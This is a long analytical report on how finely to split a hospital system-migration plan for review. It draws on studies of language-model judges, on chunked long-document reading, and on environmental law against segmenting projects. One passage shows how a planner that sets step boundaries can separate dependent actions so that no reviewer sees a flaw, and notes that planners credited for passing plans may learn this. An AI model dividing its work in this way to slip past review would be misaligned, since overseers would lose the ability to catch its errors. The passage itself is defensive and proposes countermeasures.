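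The models in Chen's study were answering questions, not reviewing work. The closest evidence on plans comes from *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), in which models wrote many versions of a workflow and the most common version was selected. When Qwen3.5-9B selected a wrong workflow this way, repeating the experiment led to the same wrong choice in 24 of 25 cases. Many of the wrong choices looked well-formed but used the wrong tool in one step or had an error in how one step depended on another. With GPT-4o-mini, a different method of writing the workflows led to the same wrong choice in only 5 of 22 cases.

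This suggests that changing the check is more useful than repeating it. Pushkin and Abbé likewise found that different models struggled with largely different moves, and Chen concludes that the gains from combining models come from those that fail on different questions. For the hospital, a second reviewer who knows the laboratory system would probably help more than four more who know only the records system.

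### A fixed number of hours

Repeating a check takes time, and small steps take up more of it. Suppose reading one action takes a minutes and each reviewer needs o minutes to get oriented at the start of each step. With H minutes in total, the hospital can afford

$$\frac{H}{T\,(a+o/m)}$$

complete passes through the plan, rounded down. With one minute of reading per action and the same three minutes of orientation per step as before, a pass through the 64 single actions takes 256 minutes. A pass through 16 steps of four takes 112 minutes, and a pass through the single block takes 67.

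In the next table, the hospital has 260 minutes, and the miss rates are the 10%, 20% and 60% from the dose-conversion example. We assume that the plan has one flaw, which falls within a single step at every step size, that each pass uses a new reviewer, and that any rejection stops the plan. In the last column, every reviewer misses the same 10% of flaws, and the remaining misses are independent.

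| Actions per step (m) | Passes | Chance of missing the flaw, independent misses | Chance of missing the flaw, some shared misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 64 | 3 | 22% | 25% |

If misses are independent, steps of four are best. This calculation leaves out boundary flaws, so orientation time alone is enough to make an intermediate size best. Without orientation time, the hospital could make four passes at every size, and single actions would be much better, with a 0.01% chance of missing the flaw compared with 0.16% for steps of four.

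If the reviewers miss some of the same errors, the second pass helps much less, and reviewing single actions is slightly better again. However, reviewing single actions would produce more false alarms. At the earlier rate of 1% per sound step, the chance of at least one false alarm is 47% for one pass through 64 steps and 28% for two passes through 16.

The hospital could save orientation time by having the same person read a step twice, but that person would probably miss the same things again. In a test of 14 language models by Tsui, cited by Han, the models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking their work, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. A planner that rechecks its own plan is therefore a poor substitute for a new reviewer, at least if the planner is a language model like those tested.

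To choose between smaller steps and more passes, the hospital needs to know how much its reviewers' misses overlap. Han shows that two verdicts on each flaw are enough to estimate the correlation. But the flaws should be ones the planner really made, because planted flaws may be easier to see than those a capable planner leaves behind. Even then, the share of flaws that no reviewer would ever catch is hard to measure. With five verdicts per flaw, a flaw that every reviewer would miss often looks the same as one that reviewers miss nine times out of ten, because the second kind will get five approvals 59% of the time.

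## Experiments that varied the size of the reviewed piece

The most direct way to find a good step size is to cut the same material into pieces of several sizes, have reviewers judge them, and count the mistakes at each size. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with plans. Researchers have come closer in fact-checking, where a judge decides whether evidence supports a claim, and in tasks that involve reading very long documents. The judges in those experiments were language models, most of them much weaker than today's best, so the patterns are more useful to the hospital than the exact numbers.

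### Claims with up to 16 facts

Lu and colleagues started with texts by ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity that human annotators had already broken into single facts, such as "The String is a collection of poetry". They merged these facts in pairs, then kept merging until they had claims of 16 facts. They also split single facts into fragments with almost no content, such as "String exists", and counted each fragment as half a fact.

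Three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each judged the claims under three conditions: with retrieved passages as evidence, with worked examples of verdicts, and with neither. To compare claim sizes, the researchers measured each model's confidence, which is the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". A model that gives 80% to one and 20% to the other has a confidence of 0.6. Confidence had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy across sources, claim sizes and judges.

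With retrieved passages, the judges' confidence was highest at different claim sizes: one fact for Llama3-8B, two for an older Llama model, and four for a version of T5 with extra training in fact-checking.

In one respect, this tests size more cleanly than a plan would, because a merged claim is true exactly when each of its facts is true, so splitting it can't create a boundary flaw. Two of these three judges still did better with more than one fact at a time, which supports the idea that a tiny piece can give a reviewer too little information. Plans also have dependencies, which give the hospital another reason to avoid the smallest size.

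### A splitter trained on confidence

Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to choose the size. For each piece of a claim, the network chooses whether to have a language model split it in two. Its reward is the change in the judge's average confidence after the split. The splitting stops when the network has chosen to leave every remaining piece whole.

Compared with four fixed sets of splitting instructions, the trained splitter raised confidence by 0.07 on average. It raised accuracy by 0.12 on Perplexity's claims with two or four facts, but on ChatGPT's claims with four facts, accuracy fell by about 0.2 on average. Across both sources and both sizes, accuracy changed by only about 0.01. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the splitter sometimes raised confidence without improving accuracy, and suggest that the judge was too weak for ChatGPT's harder claims.

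The rule for combining verdicts suggests another explanation. Lu and colleagues counted a claim as true only if the judge approved every piece. When the judge had no retrieved passages, six of the eight scores for the fixed methods on ChatGPT's four-fact claims were exactly 0.835, and five of the eight on Perplexity's were exactly 0.392. A judge that rejected every claim would produce this repetition, because its accuracy would always equal the share of claims that were false. If this happened, about 84% of ChatGPT's four-fact claims were false, but only 39% of Perplexity's were. A splitter that simply led the judge to approve more claims would improve accuracy on Perplexity's claims and reduce it on ChatGPT's, as happened here.

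If this is right, the splitter mostly changed how readily the judge approved claims. The hospital could make the same mistake if it compared step sizes by accuracy alone. A reviewer who rejects everything never misses a flaw, so the hospital needs to count misses and false alarms separately.

### The rule for combining verdicts

When reviewers judge a claim or plan in pieces, someone has to turn their verdicts into one decision. Suppose a claim has n parts, one of which is false. A judge misses a false part with probability b and wrongly rejects a true part with probability f, independently for each part. If the judge must approve every part, the false claim gets through with probability

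$$b\,(1-f)^{n-1}$$

Under a majority rule, the outcome is very different. The table uses three parts, with b at 20% and f at 10% (invented numbers).

| Rule | True claim approved | Claim with one false part approved | The same, with a perfect judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every part must pass | 73% | 16% | 0% |
| Most parts must pass | 97% | 85% | 100% |

A majority rule makes sense when several people judge the same part, but not when they judge different parts of a plan that fails if any part fails. Under that rule, the hospital would go ahead with the faulty dose conversion because the other 15 steps were sound.

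Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, give two conflicting accounts of their rule for combining the verdicts on a claim's parts. They first describe taking the majority verdict, but later rule out a majority vote and say that any refuted part refutes the whole claim. Their worked example fits only the second account. It compares two claims about how a gene variant affects nerve cells, identical except that one describes the variant as "delaying" degeneration and the other as "causing" it. The judge supports two parts of the false claim and refutes the third. Tran and colleagues count this as a correct rejection, whereas a majority vote would have approved the claim. They probably used the stricter rule in the experiment too, but the example doesn't show how they calculated the overall scores.

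One experiment tested two ways of splitting claims on five datasets. The researchers' own method checks that the pieces keep all the names, dates and numbers in the original. The other method uses the splitting instructions from FActScore, an earlier fact-checking system. Qwen3-8B did the splitting, and a version of it with extra training judged the claims.

| Dataset | Accuracy on whole claims | Split by CREDENCE | Split by FActScore's instructions |
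| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| PubHealth | 69% | 70% | 69% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51% | 67% | 58% |
| SciFact | 54% | 80% | 75% |
| CovidFact | 69% | 71% | 49% |

Splitting with FActScore's instructions did worse than not splitting on three of the five datasets, though the difference on PubHealth was tiny. Tran and colleagues blame pieces that were too small or had lost information. The splitter dropped the number from "1,000 years" in one case, and in another it changed what people "said they thought" into what they believed. If a hospital had a program rewrite its plan as separate steps, an instruction could lose "after midnight" in the same way. It would be safer to split the planner's text without rewording it.

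Some of the gain of 26 percentage points from splitting claims in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, probably came from a stricter rule that rejected a claim if any part failed. This rule makes rejections more common, which helps on SciFact because 124 of the 188 claims were false. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 66%, well above the 54% for whole claims. By the paper's count, only 12% of the claims used a conjunction to join two or more assertions, so breaking up compound claims is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Making the judge equally strict with whole claims would show how much of the gain came from the rule.

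Tran and colleagues describe a plausible way for large pieces to cause misses. If the evidence clearly supports two parts of a claim, the judge may approve the whole claim without noticing that the evidence contradicts the third part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), which also trains a splitter to suit its judge, found a recurring error of this kind, in which the splitter left a compound claim whole and the judge approved it on evidence for only part of it. A reviewer in the hospital could make a similar mistake by seeing three familiar actions in a four-action step and paying less attention to the other one.

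### Evidence for each piece

Before these newer methods appeared, researchers doubted the value of splitting claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims from several datasets into two to four facts each and counted a claim as supported only if the evidence supported every fact. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, while results for smaller specialised models were mixed. Because splitting made checking two to four times as expensive, *MiniCheck* recommended against it until it clearly improved accuracy.

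In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tried to explain why some studies reported gains from splitting and others reported losses. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, splitting helps weak judges more than strong ones because it gives them simpler claims. Splitting might therefore help the hospital's reviewers, who know less than the planner, but only if the simpler pieces still contain what the reviewers need.

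*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* tested this with rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news. The researchers collected 399 claims and split them into 1,169 parts, about three per claim. Three doctoral students judged the parts and marked the passages of news articles that supported their verdicts. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged the claims that the students' sources could show to be true or false.

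The 0.06 gain in F1 mentioned at the start came from a version in which the model received each part with its own evidence and the students' verdict on that part. The table shows the results of the other versions.

| What the model saw | F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| Whole claim with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with all the evidence, no verdicts | 0.581 |
| Parts with all the evidence and the students' verdicts | 0.587 |
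| Parts with their own evidence, no verdicts | 0.549 |
| Parts with their own evidence and the students' verdicts | 0.627 |
| Parts with their own evidence and Qwen's verdicts | 0.596 |
| Parts with all the evidence and Qwen's verdicts | 0.434 |

When the evidence was matched to the parts but the model had no verdicts on them, it did slightly worse than with the whole claim. When Qwen supplied those verdicts itself, the improvement fell to 0.03, less than the typical variation between runs. When all the evidence was repeated beside every part, Qwen's own verdicts made the final decision much worse than having no verdicts.

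Qwen was poor at judging single parts and correctly identified only 31% of the false ones. A language model, rather than a fixed rule, then made the final decision, so it could correct those mistakes or make them worse. This gives the hospital a reason to be careful about who makes the final decision and what they see. A manager who reads a list of confident but unreliable verdicts might make a worse decision than one who reads the plan.

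On MMM-Fact, a dataset covering many subjects, splitting claims lowered F1 by 0.07 when the model saw the parts with all the evidence repeated and no verdicts. The same approach made no clear difference on claims about COVID-19. The researchers compared only two sizes, a whole claim and its parts, so most of these comparisons varied the context and the verdicts. The results show that splitting can fail without the right context, but not which size is best.

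Splitting can also draw attention to the wrong things. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write ten separate lines of reasoning about each of 2,495 claims involving numbers or dates. A second model then chose the best one. When the claims were first split into yes-or-no questions, the average F1 score fell from 53.2 to 51.8 out of 100. With a majority vote in place of the second model, splitting made almost no difference.

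The drop was larger than those averages for claims labelled "conflicting", which have evidence on both sides. Their score fell from 40.3 to 35.2, while the score for false claims rose slightly. Chungkham and colleagues found that some questions concerned side issues and misled the model's reasoning. A judge also has to weigh the parts of a conflicting claim against one another, and splitting them up may make that harder. Chungkham and colleagues also argue that ten attempts at a whole claim already cover most of its aspects, so splitting adds little. The hospital might likewise get some of the benefit of small steps by having several people read larger ones.

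### Long documents in chunks

In Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, the material is a finished text, which makes the cutting more like splitting a finished plan. Several copies of a language model each read one chunk, and another copy combines their answers. The researchers compare the resulting score with the ideal score and divide the loss among three causes:

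$$\frac{\text{score achieved}}{\text{ideal score}} = \rho_{\text{task}}\times\rho_{\text{agg}}\times\rho_{\text{model}}$$

The factor ρ_task is the share of the ideal score that remains possible if the models read every chunk perfectly and combine the results as well as possible. It falls when the answer depends on relations between chunks. The factor ρ_agg is the share that the real combining model keeps when given perfect results from the chunks, and ρ_model accounts for mistakes in reading the chunks. If the factors were 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system would get 68% of the ideal score.

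For the hospital, a low ρ_task corresponds to many boundary flaws and a low ρ_model to many missed internal flaws. Smaller chunks tend to raise ρ_model and lower ρ_task. Xu and colleagues prove that, on long enough inputs, fixed-size chunks beat a single reading, even when a weaker model reads the chunks, if the single reader's losses grow faster than linearly with length and splitting adds no more than a fixed loss per chunk. The first condition is like the earlier one that s be above 1. The second would fail for a plan in which every action depends on every other.

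The researchers split texts of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The tasks were to look up a value in a long list, find a number such as the second smallest, answer questions, summarise a book, and identify a speaker whose name the researchers had removed from a script. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B. All scores run from 0 to 1, but the tasks use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

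| Task | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | Whole text | Best size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up a value | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 16,000 or 32,000 |
| Finding a number | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 16,000 |
| Open questions | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 16,000 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 4,000 |
| Summary | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 8,000 |
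| Naming the speaker | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.18 | Whole text |

An intermediate size did best in most rows. On open questions, chunks of 1,000 tokens did worse than no splitting, while chunks of 16,000 did better than either. The multiple-choice scores are less convincing. Several are close to 0.25, the expected score from guessing among four options, so the peak at 4,000 may be partly luck.

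Splitting the script did not improve scores when the task was to name the speaker. Llama's score rose almost steadily with chunk size but never passed its score on the whole script. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.12 to 0.18 on chunks and 0.19 on the whole script. Clues to a character's identity can come from conversations throughout a script, and a reader who sees only one scene may not recognise them as clues. Even with the whole script, the models got fewer than one in five right.

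The biggest gains came on tasks where a reader can answer part of the question from one chunk. On the number task, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 0.11 on the whole list to 0.55 in chunks of 4,000 tokens, while the stronger GPT-4o got 0.33 on the whole list. The hospital hopes for a similar result, with weaker reviewers doing better on small pieces than a stronger reviewer does on the whole plan.

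Small pieces worked here partly because the researchers had a language model rewrite the instructions. Suppose the task was to find the second smallest number in a list. If the two smallest numbers were in different chunks, the second smallest overall would be the smallest in its own chunk, so readers looking for the second smallest number in each chunk would miss it. Instead, each reader returned the two smallest numbers in its chunk, and the combining model chose from those. Interface statements similarly list the minutes for each of the hospital's eight outages so that someone can add them up.

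Overlapping the chunks did not help much. Adding 1,000 tokens of overlap to 16,000-token chunks lowered Llama's score on open questions from 0.63 to 0.54, raised its summary score by 0.01, and left its score for naming speakers unchanged. A small overlap helps a reader only if the missing information is close to the boundary, and the hospital's actions 30 and 58 are too far apart for it to help.

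These tests are among the best evidence that an intermediate size can be better than either extreme when the material is already written. But the models were answering questions rather than deciding whether to approve something, and a missed flaw in a plan might matter much more than one wrong detail in a summary.

### Finding the best size from a few samples

The best chunk size varied between models as well as tasks. On open questions, it was 32,000 tokens for GPT-4o-mini and 16,000 for Llama, while Qwen2.5-72B did equally well with 8,000 and 16,000. Testing every size on every document would take many runs, so Xu and colleagues tried choosing the size from a small sample. For each size, they picked a few documents at random and ran the system on them. They then chose the size with the highest average score.

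They tested this with three models on two tasks, open questions and summaries, which gives six cases. The table compares the choice made from each sample with the results on all the documents.

| Documents per size | Cases where the sample found a best size | Average score lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 of 6 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 4 of 6 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 5 of 6 | under 0.01 |

Xu and colleagues say as few as three to five samples are enough to get close to the best size. Five look adequate here, but three are not very reliable. With three, Llama's score on open questions would have been 0.55 instead of 0.63. The samples also came from the same documents the researchers used for the full comparison, so agreement is a little more likely than it would be on new material.

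The method could suit the hospital, which needs only a rough idea of the best size. But the hospital would learn much less from ten planted flaws per size than Xu and colleagues learned from ten documents, because a reviewer either catches a flaw or misses it, while a summary can score anywhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose reviewers miss 10% of flaws at one step size and 20% at another. If the hospital plants ten independent flaws at each size, the better size will show fewer misses 62% of the time. They will tie 21% of the time, and the worse size will look better 16%. With 100 flaws at each size, the better one will show fewer misses about 97% of the time. The hospital could start with a small test to rule out very bad sizes, then plant more flaws at the two or three that remain.

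### How often to check work in progress

Chen and colleagues varied how often a checker scores a solution while a language model is still writing it. The model writes in steps, each ending at a blank line. In one setting, the checker scores 64 partial solutions to a mathematics problem and keeps the best 16. If the checker runs every g steps, the model extends each of the 16 by g − 1 steps and then writes four versions of the next step, which gives the checker another 64 partial solutions to score.

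The best interval between checks depended on the model writing the solution. On a standard set of 500 competition problems, the strongest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did best with a check every third step. Its peak accuracy was about 4% higher than with a check at every step, and it reached about 88% accuracy with a quarter of the computing that checking every step needed for a similar result. A smaller Qwen model did best with a check every second step and got worse with a check every fourth step. Llama-3.2-3B, which had no special training in mathematics, needed a check at every step.

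Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model can write several correct steps in a row, so computing power is better used to explore more solutions than to check each one so often. Many checks also added little information, as the checker's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps more than half the time. But the three pairs differed in more than the writer's strength, since the smaller Qwen model had a much larger checker than the other two writers.

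Difficulty had no consistent effect on how often to check. Within the standard set, harder problems needed more frequent checks, but on the AIME, a more difficult competition, all three pairs tended to do better with less frequent ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the AIME problems may benefit from a wider search, or that the checker's scores for single steps may be less reliable there.

This experiment doesn't show that the hospital can check every third action if its planner is good enough, because the checker in the experiment only has to rank partial solutions. If it scored every solution too high by the same amount, it would still choose the right one, but a plan reviewer with that bias would approve flawed plans. The system would also return a solution even if all 64 were wrong, whereas the hospital needs to know if its only plan is unsafe.

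*Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* compares checking every step with checking once at the end. Its theory predicts that frequent checks are better when problems are hard or computing power is plentiful. But the theory assumes that finer checks are more accurate, so its predictions can't be evidence that they are.

The paper's experiments don't fully support the theory either. With the larger computing budget, checking every step raised accuracy on hard problems from 55.4% to 63.1% but lowered it on easy ones from 89.7% to 87.4%. The paper still describes frequent checks as better for both. The researchers also used different checking models for the two approaches, so any difference in accuracy may come from the checkers rather than from how often they ran. On the AIME's 30 problems, frequent checks led to ten correct answers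 (33.3%) and a final check to eight (26.7%), a difference of only two problems.

### The experiments compared

The table shows what each experiment varied and how much the hospital can learn from it. Language models did the judging in every experiment.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Main result | How far it applies to plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lu and colleagues | Size, from half a fact to 16 facts | Confidence and accuracy | Judges peaked at different sizes | Isolates size well, but the facts don't depend on each other |
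| *MiniCheck* | Whole claims or two to four facts | Fact-checking performance | No consistent gain | A reason to test splitting before paying for it |
| *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* | Splitting, evidence and verdicts on parts | F1 | Up 0.06 with matched evidence and human verdicts, down 0.07 on another dataset | Shows that reviewers need the right context, but not the best size |
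| Chungkham and colleagues | Whole claims or separate questions | F1 | Down 1.5 points or almost unchanged | Separate questions can distract a reviewer from the main one |
| Tran and colleagues | Method of splitting, and probably strictness | Accuracy | Their own method gained up to 26 points, while another lost up to 20 | Part of the gain may come from stricter verdicts |
| Xu and colleagues | Chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens | Scores on six tasks | Intermediate sizes usually did best, but splitting failed at naming speakers | Closest to cutting up a finished plan, though nobody had to approve or reject anything |
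| Chen and colleagues | Steps between checks | Accuracy of the chosen answer | Every third step for a strong writer, every step for a weak one | Concerns choosing between drafts, not approving a finished plan |

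## Where to place the boundaries

So far the hospital has mostly been choosing how many actions to put in each step. It also has to choose which actions to group together, and two splits with the same number of steps can give very different assurance.

### One cut through eight actions

Suppose actions 45 to 52, on Sunday morning, set up staff accounts and patients' wristbands.

| Action | What it does | Relies on |
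| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | Creates staff accounts in the new system | None of the others |
| 46 | Gives each account its access rights | 45 |
| 47 | Sends staff their passwords | 45, 46 |
| 48 | Sets the ward printers to a wristband size | None of the others |
| 49 | Loads the wristband template | 48 |
| 50 | Prints a test wristband | 48, 49 |
| 51 | Scans the test wristband at a bedside | 50 |
| 52 | Prints wristbands for all patients | 46, 48, 49, 51 |

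The list has 11 dependencies. Splitting it into steps of four actions puts a boundary after action 48, and four dependencies cross it. One reviewer sees a printer setting among the staff accounts, and the other sees a template with no printer setting to compare it with. If the printers are set for bands 25 mm wide and the template is 30 mm wide, each step looks fine on its own. Moving the boundary one action earlier lets the same reviewer see both widths. One dependency still crosses the boundary, because action 52 needs an account with permission to print in bulk.

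The next table uses the invented risks from the earlier example. A step of m actions has 0.0005m² missed internal flaws, and each crossing has a 0.5% chance of an uncaught boundary flaw.

| Cut after action | 45 | 46 | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sizes of the two steps | 1, 7 | 2, 6 | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 6, 2 | 7, 1 |
| Crossing dependencies | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
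| Flaws expected to survive | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.045 |

The cut after action 45 crosses only two dependencies, but it leaves seven actions in one step and does hardly better than the equal cut. So the hospital can't just minimise crossings, because it would end up with a few very small steps and one huge one.

To see how this affects assurance, suppose the whole plan consisted of eight stretches like this one, with no dependencies between them. Both splits below have 16 steps.

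| Risk per crossing | Chance that no flaw survives, equal cuts | The same, linked actions kept together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 75% | 84% |
| 2% | 46% | 74% |

If someone already checks the crossings well, placement makes almost no difference. If nobody does, it can matter more than step size.

The hospital lists the dependencies, groups actions that share many of them, cuts where few dependencies cross, and records any that still cross a boundary in the interface statements. For a plan in a fixed order, it can count the dependencies that cross each gap between neighbouring actions and cut where the count is low, while keeping each step to between two and six actions, the range that did nearly as well as the best size. The counting takes minutes once the list exists, but a dependency missing from the list won't affect where the cuts go.

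### Weak links and hidden decisions

The idea of cutting where connections are weak goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who called a system "nearly decomposable" if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. His example is a well-insulated building whose rooms have good walls but are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take days to even out. One can therefore study a room over a few hours without considering the others, which matter over several days only through their average temperature.

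For the hospital, a reviewer may therefore be able to ignore the details of other steps but not their totals, as with the eight short outages.

Simon thought most complex systems in nature and society were nearly decomposable, but he allowed that we may fail to notice or understand the ones that aren't. Some plans can't be split well without cutting many dependencies. If each of the eight actions above depended on all the others, there would be 28 dependencies. An equal cut would cross 16 of them, and a three-five cut would cross 15. Getting far below that would require making one step tiny, which would leave the other nearly as hard to review as the whole. When a plan is this interconnected, the hospital has to review larger pieces or change the plan. For instance, keeping the old system's backups for another week would remove the dependency between actions 30 and 58.

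Simon's idea doesn't require the actions in a step to be consecutive. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, argued that in software they usually shouldn't be. His example is a small program that reads lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. Parnas divided it in two ways. In the first, four modules follow the order of processing, from input to output, and a fifth controls them. The second has six modules, each hiding a decision that might change, such as how the program stores its lines, so that the others don't rely on it.

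Changing how the program packs characters in memory would mean changing every module in the first version but only one in the second. Changing how it stores the rotations would mean changing three modules in the first and one in the second. The finished programs could be identical, so the difference comes entirely from how Parnas divided them into modules. He concluded that it is "almost always incorrect" to base that division on a flowchart.

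Parnas wanted to make software easier to change, and he calls his claim that the second version is also easier to understand a "subjective judgment". His paper contains no measurements of reviewers' errors. But the flowchart problem applies directly to the hospital's plan, because its steps follow the clock, so even large steps separate actions 30 and 58. If one reviewer instead reads everything about the old system's backups, the two actions come one after the other. The hospital doesn't need a dependency list for this, because searching the plan for "backup" would find both.

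Grouping by subject has drawbacks too. An action may belong to several subjects, so reviewers will read some actions more than once. Each reviewer also needs the times as well as the actions, or they could miss a timing flaw such as the laboratory gap.

Parnas also found a mistake in the second version. Its description of the rotations specified a particular order that the other modules didn't need, which ruled out some reasonable ways of writing the program. Interface statements can also specify more than is needed. If action 49's statement specifies a particular brand of wristband when the printers only need a certain width, a harmless change of supplier will look like a broken guarantee.

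### Steps made for planning

The easiest way to split a plan is at the planner's own headings. But the planner chose them to make the plan easier to write, and they may not make it easier to check.

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, studied where planners should break up a task. They analysed all 11,117 possible maps of eight connected locations. On each map, a planner has to find a route between two locations and can pick a subgoal on the way, as someone walking to the post office might first work out how to reach a familiar café. The researchers scored each subgoal by the length of the resulting route plus the time a search program took to find that route.

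The best subgoals depended on the search program: they were mostly locations on many shortest routes if it tried short routes before longer ones, and mostly locations with many direct connections if it wandered at random. People had already proposed both rules of thumb, and the result gives a reason for using them. In an experiment with 806 people and 30 of the maps, participants' choices best fitted the rule of picking locations on many shortest routes.

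Neither rule looks for places where few connections cross. One of the rival methods in the comparison does, but on one map it favored a boundary away from the best subgoal for planning, which was the bottleneck, the single location joining the two halves. On a more symmetrical map with an obvious bottleneck, all the methods gave similar answers. The planner's headings are therefore probably good enough for review when a plan has clearly separate parts, and less reliable when it doesn't.

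The comparison with a plan is loose, because connections on these maps are possible moves rather than dependencies, and nobody reviewed the routes. But the hospital's plan has the same problem. "Old system locked by midnight" is a natural milestone because it gives the planner a fixed starting point for working out Sunday. Much of Sunday's work relies on it for the same reason, so a lot crosses a boundary placed there, including the laboratory results.

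Some steps in a plan also look wrong on their own. *A space of goals*, a paper on how people with limited information choose subgoals, describes a mountaineering technique called "aiming off". In poor visibility, a walker deliberately heads to one side of the goal, typically to reach a path or stream that leads to it. A reviewer who saw only the first leg would reject it as a mistake.

### If the planner draws the boundaries

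A planner who also chooses the boundaries can turn an internal flaw into a boundary flaw without changing any actions. Actions 14 and 16 together delete drugs from patients' lists. When the plan is split into steps of four actions, starting at action 1, one reviewer sees both. If the planner shifts every boundary two actions earlier, one step ends at action 14 and the next starts at 15, so no reviewer sees both.

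Planners who get credit when their plans pass may learn, even unintentionally, to divide them in whatever way draws the fewest objections. But planners also know the dependencies better than anyone else, so excluding planners completely would waste that knowledge.

A reasonable compromise is for the planner to write the dependency list and for someone else to draw the boundaries once the plan is final. That person can check the list by searching for shared objects, like the backups. They could also place the first boundary at random. If each step has m actions and the two halves of a flaw are d actions apart, with d smaller than m, random placement separates them with probability d/m. For actions 14 and 16 and steps of four, the probability is 50%, compared with 100% if a dishonest planner draws the boundaries. Random placement doesn't help with actions 30 and 58, which are too far apart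 to fit in one step.

### Environmental law's rule against splitting

Environmental lawyers have argued about this problem for decades, because developers often have to submit plans for review and can often decide what counts as one plan. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, including permits for private projects, before approving them. Courts developed a rule against "segmentation", which means dividing a project so that no study covers the whole.

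*DC Circuit Invalidates FERC Approval of Natural Gas Pipeline* (2014), a note by the law firm Hunton & Williams, lists four tests for whether an agency may review physically connected projects separately. Each project should have logical end points and substantial independent utility, meaning it would be useful even if nobody built the others. It should also leave alternatives open and not commit federal funds irretrievably to closely related projects.

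In the D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), the energy regulator FERC failed these tests by separately reviewing four upgrades that Tennessee Gas had proposed to one leg of the same pipeline. FERC argued that the upgrades were separate because each added capacity of its own. The court disagreed because they were connected, interdependent and proposed at around the same time. According to *D.C. Circuit to FERC*, a legal commentary on the ruling, the judges compared the pipeline to a highway between two major points. A logical end point means much less in a web of city roads. Plans like the hospital's can have the same problem, since a web of dependencies may offer no natural place to stop.

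Several of the upgrades were already in place by the time the court ruled. A hospital that discovers on Monday that it should have reviewed two steps together is in a similar position.

European law has a comparable rule, mainly from the EU's Court of Justice. The EU's directive on environmental assessment covers some kinds of project automatically, while others need an assessment only if they are likely to have significant effects. This gives developers and governments a reason to keep each piece small. In a 2004 case brought by the European Commission, Spain argued that it had not needed to assess a section of railway between Valencia and Tarragona because the section was too short to fall under the directive's rule on long-distance lines. The court rejected this argument because accepting it would let governments avoid assessing any long railway by building it in short sections. In other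 cases, the court has said that several projects can't all escape assessment if their combined effects are likely to be significant.

### The American rule since 2025

Two changes in 2025 weakened the American rule. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide regulations, which had required agencies to study "connected actions" together. It did so through an interim rule in early 2025 and a final one in January 2026 (Global ELR, *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, 2026). The Supreme Court also ruled, by eight votes to none, that a regulator approving a railway in Utah did not have to consider separate projects at either end of the line, and it told lower courts to defer to agencies' choices about the scope of a review (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025).

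The choice of boundary can leave most of a project out of a review. One company planned a pipeline running about 155 miles through Texas to the Mexican border, but FERC reviewed only the last 1,000 feet, roughly 0.1% of the distance. The D.C. Circuit upheld that choice in *Sierra Club and Public Citizen v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025). FERC had drawn the line at around 1,000 feet for three decades and left the rest to state regulators. This boundary also removed most of the alternatives. FERC had defined the project's purpose as joining two pipelines at the border, and once the route on either side was fixed, only one short crossing could join them.

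The environmental groups also said the company was calling its pipeline "intrastate" to avoid a federal review and would carry gas from other states later. The judges replied that nobody could know this yet and that FERC could revisit the matter if it happened. A fixed rule like FERC's prevents planners from moving the boundary for each new project, but a planner who knows the rule can design around it.

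A second case, *Sierra Club v. FERC* (2025), concerned a 32-mile pipeline and the power plant it would supply. The D.C. Circuit held that agencies no longer have to analyse projects outside their own authority, so FERC could treat the plant separately. One of the three judges did not join that part. But the public body building the plant had covered both the plant and the pipeline in its own 1,662-page study.

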